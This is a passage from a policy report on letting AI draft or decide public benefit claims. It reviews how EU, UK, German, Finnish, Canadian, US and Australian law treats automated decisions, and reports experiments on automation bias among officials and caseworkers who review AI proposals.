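Chohlas-Wood simulated the AI rather than testing a real one. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags are genuine. Checking a flag is assumed to take five minutes and to correct a genuine error 80% of the time, whereas searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and corrects an error, if there is one, half the time. Under these assumptions, an hour spent on flags corrects about 7.7 errors. If three in ten of the high-risk cases had an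 error in the part searched, an hour of searching would correct errors in about 0.9 cases. Much of the AI's advantage therefore comes from the assumptions, although combined review remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied them.

The costs include only reviewers' time, not building the system. The simulation also doesn't measure wrongful refusals, delays or extra requests for documents, all of which matter to applicants. The results support the idea that a state can correct many errors with a small amount of well-targeted human review, but they provide no evidence that the AI could decide the cases itself.

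### The Emirati plan

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most governments in announcing plans for AI to act on its own. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a two-year plan to move half of the government's work to agentic AI, with the aim of "autonomous execution and decision-making". He expects lower costs and faster services, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The rollout will be phased, with continuous assessment of performance and impact.

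The government will also judge ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt AI. This gives them a strong reason to move AI to the next stage and very little reason to move it back, unless the government also judges them on wrongful decisions and successful appeals.

The Cabinet has since approved much of the organisation behind the plan. In May it defined each ministry's responsibilities, chose a first group of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and launched training for 80,000 federal employees, as described in Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. tbreak (2026) reports that in September the Cabinet approved 32 AI advisers, which analyse policies and legislation and make recommendations to ministers but do not take decisions.

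On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies can build and run agents. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists the targets. Half of government operations, services and procedures should move to models "supported by Agentic AI", a looser phrase than April's. Operations should take at least 50% less time, and the quality and accuracy of government outputs should improve by 90%. The Cabinet also reviewed plans for Mira, an assistant that will take people's requests for government services from March 2027.

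Two days later, the government named the first 17 companies and organisations to join FedAI (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). Nine technology companies are supporting the staff training (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*).

Officials say that people will remain in charge. The guiding principle at a workshop in August was "human leads, AI enables", according to the news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In October the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, described a federal "control tower" that records what agents do and how they make decisions, so that staff and other AI systems can audit them continuously. Khalil (2026) reports in *Omar Al Olama*, an article in the newspaper Emarat Al Youm, that the minister also wants international rules to stop autonomous systems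 from deciding to kill people or launch weapons.

Human leadership of this kind is compatible with full automation. People in a control tower are on the loop if they can stop an agent in time, and out of the loop if they only read its records afterwards. In either case, no one has to approve a decision before it affects someone. The Cabinet has not announced which decisions about individuals will still need that approval. The 50% target does not settle this either, because a ministry could move half of its procedures to AI by automating reminders and document checks, or by letting software decide on permits and penalties.

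There is almost no evidence about outcomes. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support started work in May, but gives no results for them. The UAE government does not appear to have published error rates, appeal figures or comparisons with its officials. The 90% target for accuracy will also be hard to check without a starting figure. An office that is already right 95% of the time can't become 90% more accurate, though it could cut its errors by 90%, from 5% to 0.5%.

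## What the law allows machines to decide

Before an AI can decide Rosa's claim alone, her city needs legal permission as well as good test results. Some laws prohibit automated decisions but list exceptions, while others permit them with safeguards. In Germany and Finland, permission depends on whether the decision requires judgement. In Canada, an agency's duties increase with the harm its system could do.

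Administrative law and data-protection law usually both apply to a claim, and a city must comply with both. Administrative law determines who has the power to decide the claim, and therefore whether the city may let software use that power. Data-protection law protects the person whose details the software processes. If the legislature gave a power only to officials, data-protection law cannot extend it to software.

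### The European prohibition

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The EU Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition, so a claimant does not have to object first. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises them and lays down suitable safeguards.

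Only the exception for authorising laws is much use to a benefit office. Rosa has no contract with the city, and she could hardly consent freely if her rent depended on it. Without an authorising law, an award that an AI makes alone would be unlawful even if the amount were right.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states then dropped the change. No amendment to Article 22 appears to have become law since. The proposal mattered more to banks and insurers than to benefit offices, because it would mainly have made it easier to automate decisions about contracts, and public bodies would still have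 needed an authorising law.

### When a score is a decision

Article 22 seems not to cover the proposing stage, because a person makes the final decision. The Court of Justice complicated this reading in December 2023 with its judgment on SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions.

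The court disagreed, for these reasons:

1. The word "decision" in the GDPR is broad enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score itself therefore had a significant effect on the applicant.
3. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would fall into a gap. Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had not made.

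The court concluded that scoring a person is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract with that person.

Under this reasoning, a court could treat AI drafts as decisions if a city's officials approve nearly all of them. The city would then need an authorising law for a system it believed was only making proposals. Rosa could also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data.

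But the SCHUFA judgment does not settle Rosa's case. It concerned a score that one company sold to others for decisions about contracts, whereas the city both produces the draft and makes the award. Rosa therefore does not risk losing protection because the work is split between two organisations. A court would more naturally ask whether the city's own decision was "solely" automated, although the worry about evading the rule would be the same.

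The court also gave no percentage for "strongly". A percentage would not help much, because approval rates depend on the officials as well as the AI, so a court would have to find out what the officials do when a draft is wrong.

### Permission with safeguards

Britain has moved in the other direction. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention on request and contest the result.

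In the acting stage, then, British data-protection law would let an AI cut Rosa's award to 380, and its safeguards, including the right to ask for a person to step in afterwards, would help her only if she used them.

The Act is stricter about sensitive data, such as information on health, ethnic origin or trade-union membership. An organisation may not base a significant automated decision on such data, even partly, unless the person explicitly consents or the decision meets conditions that include a substantial public interest. In an ordinary housing claim, Rosa's payslip may show a union subscription, and a claimant with a disability may send medical letters. A city would have to keep these details out of the automated decision or meet the stricter conditions.

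Data-protection law does not give a British council the power to let a computer decide. The Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions on some benefits, if an official is responsible for operating it. A council that wanted to automate its own decisions would need to find a similar power in the legislation that governs those decisions.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

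Under the British Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not specify how long an official must spend on a case or what the official must read. Ministers can address this through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. A government could therefore decide whether some quick form of approval counts as meaningful.

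Regulators have been more specific about what counts as human review. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has likewise expected reviewers, in its guidance, to weigh a recommendation, consider other factors and be able to go against it. Erskine-Fox reports that on 31 March 2026 the office opened a consultation on updated guidance.

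In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's blocking of drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic, and it treated the blocks as automated decisions.

By these standards, an official in Rosa's city who has two and a half minutes and sees only the AI's summary is probably not meaningfully involved. The official has the authority to change the award but lacks the information to judge it. It would help to give the official the original documents and enough time to read them, and to keep a record of what the official considered. Neither the European guidelines nor the Uber judgment specifies how many of the AI's errors a reviewer must catch.

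The British Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision counts as "entirely" automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An official who approves every proposal unread has had that opportunity. The restriction could therefore apply to a city's decision but not to an intelligence agency's, even if officials approved both without reading them.

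### Rules that protect discretion

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion over the outcome nor a margin of judgement in applying the legal criteria. A fixed fee could qualify, but a waiver that an official "may" grant could not, however accurate the AI.

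German housing benefit, however, comes under the Social Code, and Section 31a of its tenth book allows full automation if nothing about the individual case gives a reason for an official to handle it. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would otherwise miss. If Rosa wrote that her brother was staying only until he found a flat, the city could not ignore the letter just because the form had no box for it. A possible waiver would also be a good reason to send the claim to an official. But if Rosa did not know that the length of his stay mattered, she might never mention it.

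Neither German section applies if an official makes the decision with an AI's help. The city must still exercise its discretion, and a court can overturn a decision if the official did not realise there was a choice. In the proposing stage, this rule protects Rosa better than a test based on time or approval rates would, because it depends on whether anyone considered the waiver. But she will find it hard to prove that nobody did, since the AI can write a convincing paragraph about the waiver for the official to sign.

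Finland changed its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023 to permit rule-based automated decisions. An authority may automate a matter if it requires no case-by-case judgement or if an official has already made that judgement. The system must apply rules that people drew up in advance, which excludes a language model that has learned its own criteria. The person affected must normally be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to reconsider the decision, and a human must decide that request. This remedy is not required if the automated decision grants everything the person asked for.

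Rosa's city could easily use this arrangement. An official would decide whether the brother's stay was short enough for a waiver, and a program would then calculate the award, issue the letter and start the payments. Because the official would decide before the calculation, there would be no proposed figure to approve. A language model could still summarise the file for the official, but the Finnish rules would not guarantee that the summary was complete.

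Finnish law also requires an authority to make a formal decision before it puts an automated procedure into use, and to document the rules and who is responsible for them. An auditor can then examine the instruction that treats a stay of more than six weeks as permanent. But the authority gives up the flexibility for which it might have wanted a language model.

### Duties that grow with the impact

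Unlike the guide on agents, the Canadian government's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds the federal departments it covers. It applies to systems that make an administrative decision about a client or produce an assessment that supports one, so departments have duties in the proposing stage too. They must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels.

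- Level I decisions have little or no impact, and any effects are brief and reversible.
- Level II decisions have a moderate impact that is likely to be short-term and reversible.
- Level III decisions have a high impact that is hard to reverse.
- Level IV decisions have a very high impact that nobody can reverse.

A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision. The directive also sets requirements for testing, notice, explanation and recourse, several of which become stricter at higher levels.

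Suppose a federal department ran Rosa's benefit. Reducing it by 120 a month looks like a level II decision if she could recover the money on appeal, so an AI could make it alone. If the same reduction led to her eviction, the harm would look more like level III. The department has to choose a level before it knows which claimants have savings and which are a month behind with the rent.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets the main rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, including access to government benefits. This applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, so requiring an official's approval does not exempt a system from the rules.

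Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using systems that did not comply, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum does not require a person to approve each case, and it does not directly bind the states and cities that run many benefit programs.

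The Constitution does bind American cities. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must give recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. A city that let an AI stop those payments without a hearing first would violate this rule, however well the AI had done in tests. The Constitution gives weaker protection to first applications like Rosa's.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

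The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

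Article 26 of the AI Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In the proposing stage, a city that gave officials a reject button but no time to use it would have trouble meeting this duty. In the acting stage, the Act does not generally require someone to approve each decision, so a supervisor who can monitor the system and intervene might be enough. The city would still need an authorising law under the GDPR.

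These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records a provisional agreement on 7 May to set new fixed dates, followed by a vote on the European Parliament's position on 16 June. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that the Council had already promised to approve the amendments if Parliament adopted the agreed text. The new start date for benefit systems is 2 December 2027, and public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Rosa's city could therefore start using an AI now, years before the oversight duties apply to it, although the GDPR already applies.

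### Whether a decision needs a mind

Australian courts have had to consider whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, a taxpayer owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. He asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a template, and the system sent a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, "inclusive of" estimated interest. The official did not read the letter before it went out.

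Joseph Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had not yet decided whether to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only a very small part. He argued that the letter was already a decision to cancel nearly all of it.

Two of the three judges rejected his argument, although they agreed that the natural reading of the letter favoured him. They thought a decision to cancel the interest needed both a conclusion and an outward act that expressed it. The letter was an outward act, but the official had not reached a conclusion. They accepted that the result might seem unfair but considered such a situation unlikely to arise often.

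Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the usual link between a decision and a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", and that the law had to recognise how agencies now work. He would have asked whether the act was normal practice for the agency and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown a letter because its contents differed from what an official had been thinking. The taxpayer's attempt to take the case to the High Court failed, as Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails in Pintarich* reports.

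The majority's test protected the agency in this case, although it may sound like protection for human judgement. Suppose the AI in Rosa's city drafts an award of 500 and an official approves it without noticing that it includes a waiver. The city might later argue that nobody decided to waive the reduction, and ask for the extra 120 a month back. That argument might fail, because the majority called the facts unusual and limited what it said about other kinds of case. Rosa would have a much better chance of keeping the money under Kerr's test.

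Australian legislators can state in a statute that a computer's output counts as a decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for agencies that commission new laws, says that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. It says the law should also make a person, identified by position or title, ultimately responsible, usually by treating the computer's decision as that person's own. It recommends that agencies seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a power to automate discretion, partly because software may apply fixed criteria where the law calls for a judgement on the merits.

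Naming a person as the decision-maker partly answers the argument about responsibility, because a claimant knows whose decision to challenge. But that person may not have seen the claim, since the law may treat an agency head as having made a million decisions in a year.

Australia's Parliament passed a law of this kind in August 2026 for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays out more than A$50 billion a year to support disabled people. The Parliament's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) states that the bill allows automated decisions and includes protections governing how the agency automates them. The government said the automation was for administrative work such as processing claims and payments.

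The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) thought the power went much further, warning in June that the bill expressly covered decisions involving discretion and evaluative judgement and could let a computer determine someone's support needs. The House of Representatives amended the bill on 1 July. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) lists only one change on automation, which requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. A week's notice lets people learn about a system but gives them very little time to test or challenge it.

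Australia has no general law on automated government decisions. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would create a mandatory framework, with requirements including transparency, human oversight and rights of review (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*, 2026). A September press report republished by Kate Chaney MP (2026) said the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own framework. A narrower duty begins on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act must include details of their automated decision-making in their privacy policies (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Automated Decision Making*, 2025).

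The table applies each regime to a claim like Rosa's, assuming that it covers the body that pays her benefit.

| Regime | Proposing stage | Acting stage |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Outside the prohibition if the official is meaningfully involved | Needs an authorising law with safeguards |
| United Kingdom | Outside the special rules if the official is meaningfully involved | Allowed under data-protection law with four safeguards, and stricter conditions for sensitive data; also needs a legal power |
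| Germany, social benefits | The official must consider the waiver | Allowed unless the case gives a reason for an official to handle it |
| Finland | AI may assist, but the official makes the judgement | Allowed under rules written by people, once an official has judged the waiver |
| Canada, federal | Impact assessment and other duties | Allowed at levels I and II |
| United States, federal | Duties for high-impact AI | The same duties, with human review and appeal where appropriate |
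| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Competent overseers who can reject the output | Overseers who can intervene; the GDPR must also allow the decision |
| Australia, federal | The official should reach a conclusion | Needs express authority in legislation |

### Whether the line can hold

Most of these regimes depend at some point on distinguishing human decisions from automated ones. Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024), in *Automation Bias in Public Administration*, argue that this distinction ignores what psychologists know about people who work with machines. Legal systems rely on human decisions to secure fairness and quality, but a person with automation bias may provide neither. Ruschemeier (2023), in *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector*, had already criticised the law for covering only fully automated decisions, which excludes any in which a person takes part.

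Their criticism is strongest where an agency can avoid a restriction by adding an official. If German or Finnish law bars an AI from deciding on Rosa's waiver, the city could have the same AI draft the same refusal and pay someone to sign it. A person would then formally make the decision, but the letter and the amount might not change.

SCHUFA and the rules on meaningful involvement partly address this, because they allow a court to examine whether the official who signed really made the decision. But the court needs evidence of how the official worked, and Rosa has only a letter with a name on it. The city holds the records of how long the official spent, which documents the official opened and how often officials change drafts. The GDPR requires organisations to show that they comply, which should help her, but she would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

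Those records might not settle the question either, because an official can open every document and still be swayed by the proposed figure. The city could measure this by giving officials the same old claims involving a temporary guest, with drafts that propose 380 to half of them and 500 to the other half. If 90% of those who see 500 award 500, but only 15% of those who see 380 award 500, then changing the draft changes the award in at least 75% of cases. Those officials draw "strongly" on the draft in any ordinary sense of the word. If the two groups award 500 about equally often, the draft has little overall influence, and the city has good evidence that its officials decide for themselves.

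No regime in the table expressly requires such a test. Without one, a decision is clearly automated when no person handles the case, but much harder to classify when an official approves a finished draft. The distinction between automated and human decisions matters less under Canada's directive, the American memorandum and the AI Act, because their duties cover systems that influence a decision even if a person makes it. It still matters in Canada at levels III and IV, where a person must make the final decision, and an official who approves a draft in ten seconds could appear to satisfy that requirement.

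## Controlled experiments on reviewers and on public acceptance

An official's signature protects Rosa only if the official notices when the draft is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people proposals, some with known errors, and counting how many errors they correct and how many correct proposals they wrongly override.

### Chatbot advice for benefits caseworkers

The trial closest to Rosa's situation, reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), took place between May and July 2025. Its participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for SNAP and other programmes but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules without looking anything up.

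A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each one. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that some caseworkers had a chatbot that was right 53% of the time and others had one that was always right.

The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly, and the caseworkers with suggestions averaged 70%. Those with the worst chatbots scored 57%, and those with the best, which were right at least 96% of the time, scored 76%. To separate the effects of good and bad advice, Gosciak and colleagues looked at 35 questions on which at least some participants received a wrong suggestion. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the accuracy a chatbot would need for its correct suggestions to make up for its wrong ones.

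| Questions | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | About 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | About 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | About 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | About 36% |

Wrong advice did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer unaided. An agency that starts with its simplest claims, as seems prudent, therefore needs a much more accurate AI than an agency that uses AI only for obscure rules. The figures for easy questions are rough because the experiment included only four such questions.

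The same results look worse for human approval. Caseworkers reached the right answer 19% of the time when the chatbot's suggestion was wrong, and gave a wrong answer 27% of the time when it was right. If we use those rates in the review-cost model and count every error equally, review reduces errors only when the chatbot is wrong on more than about 59% of questions.

Officials who handle one benefit every day would probably do better than the caseworkers, who cover many programmes and said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. The caseworkers also had no file to check, whereas Rosa's official can open the tenancy agreement or telephone her.

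The caseworkers also rejected correct advice. Even with a perfect chatbot, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, although copying every suggestion would have got them all right. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off in accuracy an "AI underreliance plateau". The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy barely correlated (0.04) with its real accuracy. They seem to have agreed or disagreed out of general habit, whatever the quality of the advice.

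*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a similar pattern among people who used a chatbot to search for information. Those who trusted it more were more accurate when its answer was right and less accurate when the answer was wrong. Telling officials to trust the AI less would therefore prevent some errors and cause others, so they need a way to recognise which drafts are wrong.

The suggestions also saved no time, since the median was 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without. Faster service could matter a great deal to applicants. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) reports that SNAP call centres in Missouri were so congested that nearly half of all refusals were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview. But the Los Angeles trial provides no evidence that a chatbot of this kind would shorten the queue.

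### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

Some researchers use a stricter test of automation bias: whether people follow a machine more readily than they follow a person who gives the same advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three studies of this kind in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. Both groups were told that the scores were 95% accurate.

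The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which to believe, and most believed the written assessment. In the first study, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% followed the algorithm's score and 11.9% followed the consultants'. In the second, with 904, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The third study, in February 2021, involved 1,345 civil servants. Of these, 4.8% followed the algorithm and 8.6% followed the consultants, a significant difference. The Dutch government had resigned a month earlier over the childcare-benefits affair, in which the tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% and 8.8%) and could easily be chance. This suggests that the scandal had made the others wary.

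The second and third studies also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname, and for others she had a Moroccan one. In the second study, 12.3% of participants followed the score against the teacher when she had a Moroccan surname, and 8.6% did when she had a Dutch one. The difference is significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction, but not on an ordinary two-sided test (p = 0.083).

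Most of this gap came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. In that group, 12.9% followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% against the Dutch one. Among participants who thought an algorithm had produced the scores, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The difference between the two gaps may be due to chance, but the study is weak evidence that people use an algorithm's advice selectively.

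The civil servants were instead less likely to follow a low score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (5.0%) than against the Dutch one (8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to the scandal. The participants belonged to a government-linked survey panel, so they may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced.

Selective adherence can involve professional hunches as well as stereotypes. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own judgement. An official in Rosa's city who suspects that most "temporary" guests are permanent may therefore accept a draft of 380 quickly and check a draft of 500 carefully.

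The Dutch school-board studies were an easy test of vigilance because the contradictory evidence appeared in the same table as the score, whereas in Rosa's case it might be on page 14 of the file.

Greek teachers treated marks differently when told they came from an AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong mark, telling some that a person had given the mark and others that an AI had. According to the news site Silicon Canals, 1,339 serving teachers took part, and the suggested mark was always five. This was harsh for students who had answered four of the five questions correctly, whose fair mark was eight, and generous for those who had answered only one correctly, whose fair mark was two.

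The researchers measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from the fair one. When the suggested mark was harsh, the average shortfall was 22% larger if teachers thought the suggestion came from an AI rather than a colleague. When the suggested mark was generous, its supposed source made no detectable difference.

In a benefit office, a harsh error is a wrongful refusal or an award that is too low, so these results suggest that approval may protect claimants least against the errors that harm them most. But the experiment used only one invented marking task. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able and more responsible when its mark was harsh. That explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers could randomly assign only the labels, not the teachers' beliefs.

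### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct an AI that discriminates. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

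Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the researchers warned the "generic" AI group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

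Participants followed the two AIs about equally often, so the warning made little difference. They chose the applicant with the strongest recommendation only 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the AI. Even so, the generic AI led them to choose fewer Italians. Men tended to favour women when deciding alone, but favoured men when using the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not stop German participants from favouring Germans.

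The results did not support the worry that an AI lets prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. Participants' stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

The AI also did not improve the bankers' choices. Bankers without AI earned an average of 109 points per loan, and those with the generic AI earned 110. If they had always followed its recommendation, they would have earned 120. This figure probably overstates the benefit of always following the AI, because the researchers trained it on the same applicants and did not test it on a separate group. The bankers could also contribute very little of their own, since nothing in a short profile shows how fast someone can add numbers. Without AI, they did no better than chance.

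People's reports of how much they relied on the AI were unrelated to how often they followed it. An agency therefore can't find out by asking its officials whether they are approving drafts without checking them.

### Whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

A person with an AI usually does better than the person alone, as in Los Angeles. An agency considering full automation also needs to know whether the pair does better than the AI alone. The standard meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

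The average combines experiments with opposite results. Adding the AI improved the results further when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made them worse when the AI was better. Combining the two tended to produce losses on tasks that involved choosing between options, and showed some signs of gains on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text.

Most of those experiments used older AI systems, but newer results follow the same pattern. The Los Angeles caseworkers scored below their chatbot once it was right more than about 80% of the time, and the bankers earned less than they would have by following their AI's advice. In a fact-checking experiment that the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes, people who saw a very confident AI's assessment did worse than the AI would have done alone. These results support the argument that an agency may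 eventually no longer need people to approve the AI's proposals, at least for errors that people can define and count.

Recruitment is an exception. The NERDS research group at the IT University of Copenhagen reports that recruiters working with an AI produced lists of candidates that were fairer to both sexes than either did alone. It helped if the recruiters looked at the AI's list first and then searched for more candidates themselves, which let them add people the AI had missed. An official who telephones the claimant can also add what an AI missed, unlike one who can only approve or reject a draft.

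### Why the results differ

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour depending on what they compare it with. Suppose 100 officials see an AI draft that wrongly gives Rosa 380, and 40 of them sign it. If 40 would also sign the same draft from a junior colleague, the officials show no automation bias in the sense that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested. But if only 10 would have reached 380 from the file alone, the draft has still caused 30 wrong decisions. The comparison with officials working from the file alone is the one that matters to Rosa, though the comparison with a junior colleague is more useful to a city choosing between AI and junior staff to prepare its drafts.

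How often errors occur also matters, because people tend to miss what they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in simulated X-rays of luggage. When half the bags contained a tool, the searchers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of bags did, they missed 30%. If officials behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. An agency that measured the catch rate while its AI was still poor would overestimate the share of errors that officials catch later.

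Workload has a similar effect. In an early study of "automation-induced complacency", Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system for failures in a flight simulation. They monitored it well when that was their only task, but poorly when they had other tasks and the system's reliability never varied. Most experiments on reviewers are closer to the single-task condition, because participants have no phone calls to answer and no backlog.

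Time pressure can make it harder to depart from a wrong proposal. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people were less anchored to an AI's wrong answer when they had more time to make a prediction. They suggest giving people more time when the AI is unsure. An agency could do the same for staff who review AI drafts, but only if the AI's uncertainty estimates reliably indicate when it is likely to be wrong.

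Awareness of a recent failure can make people distrustful, as it seems to have done with the Dutch civil servants. That distrust may protect claimants from a bad system, but it also means that experiments run soon after a scandal are poor predictors of how the same officials will behave five years later.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most obvious remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's proposal. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think for themselves, in a task where 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explaining the advice did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most.

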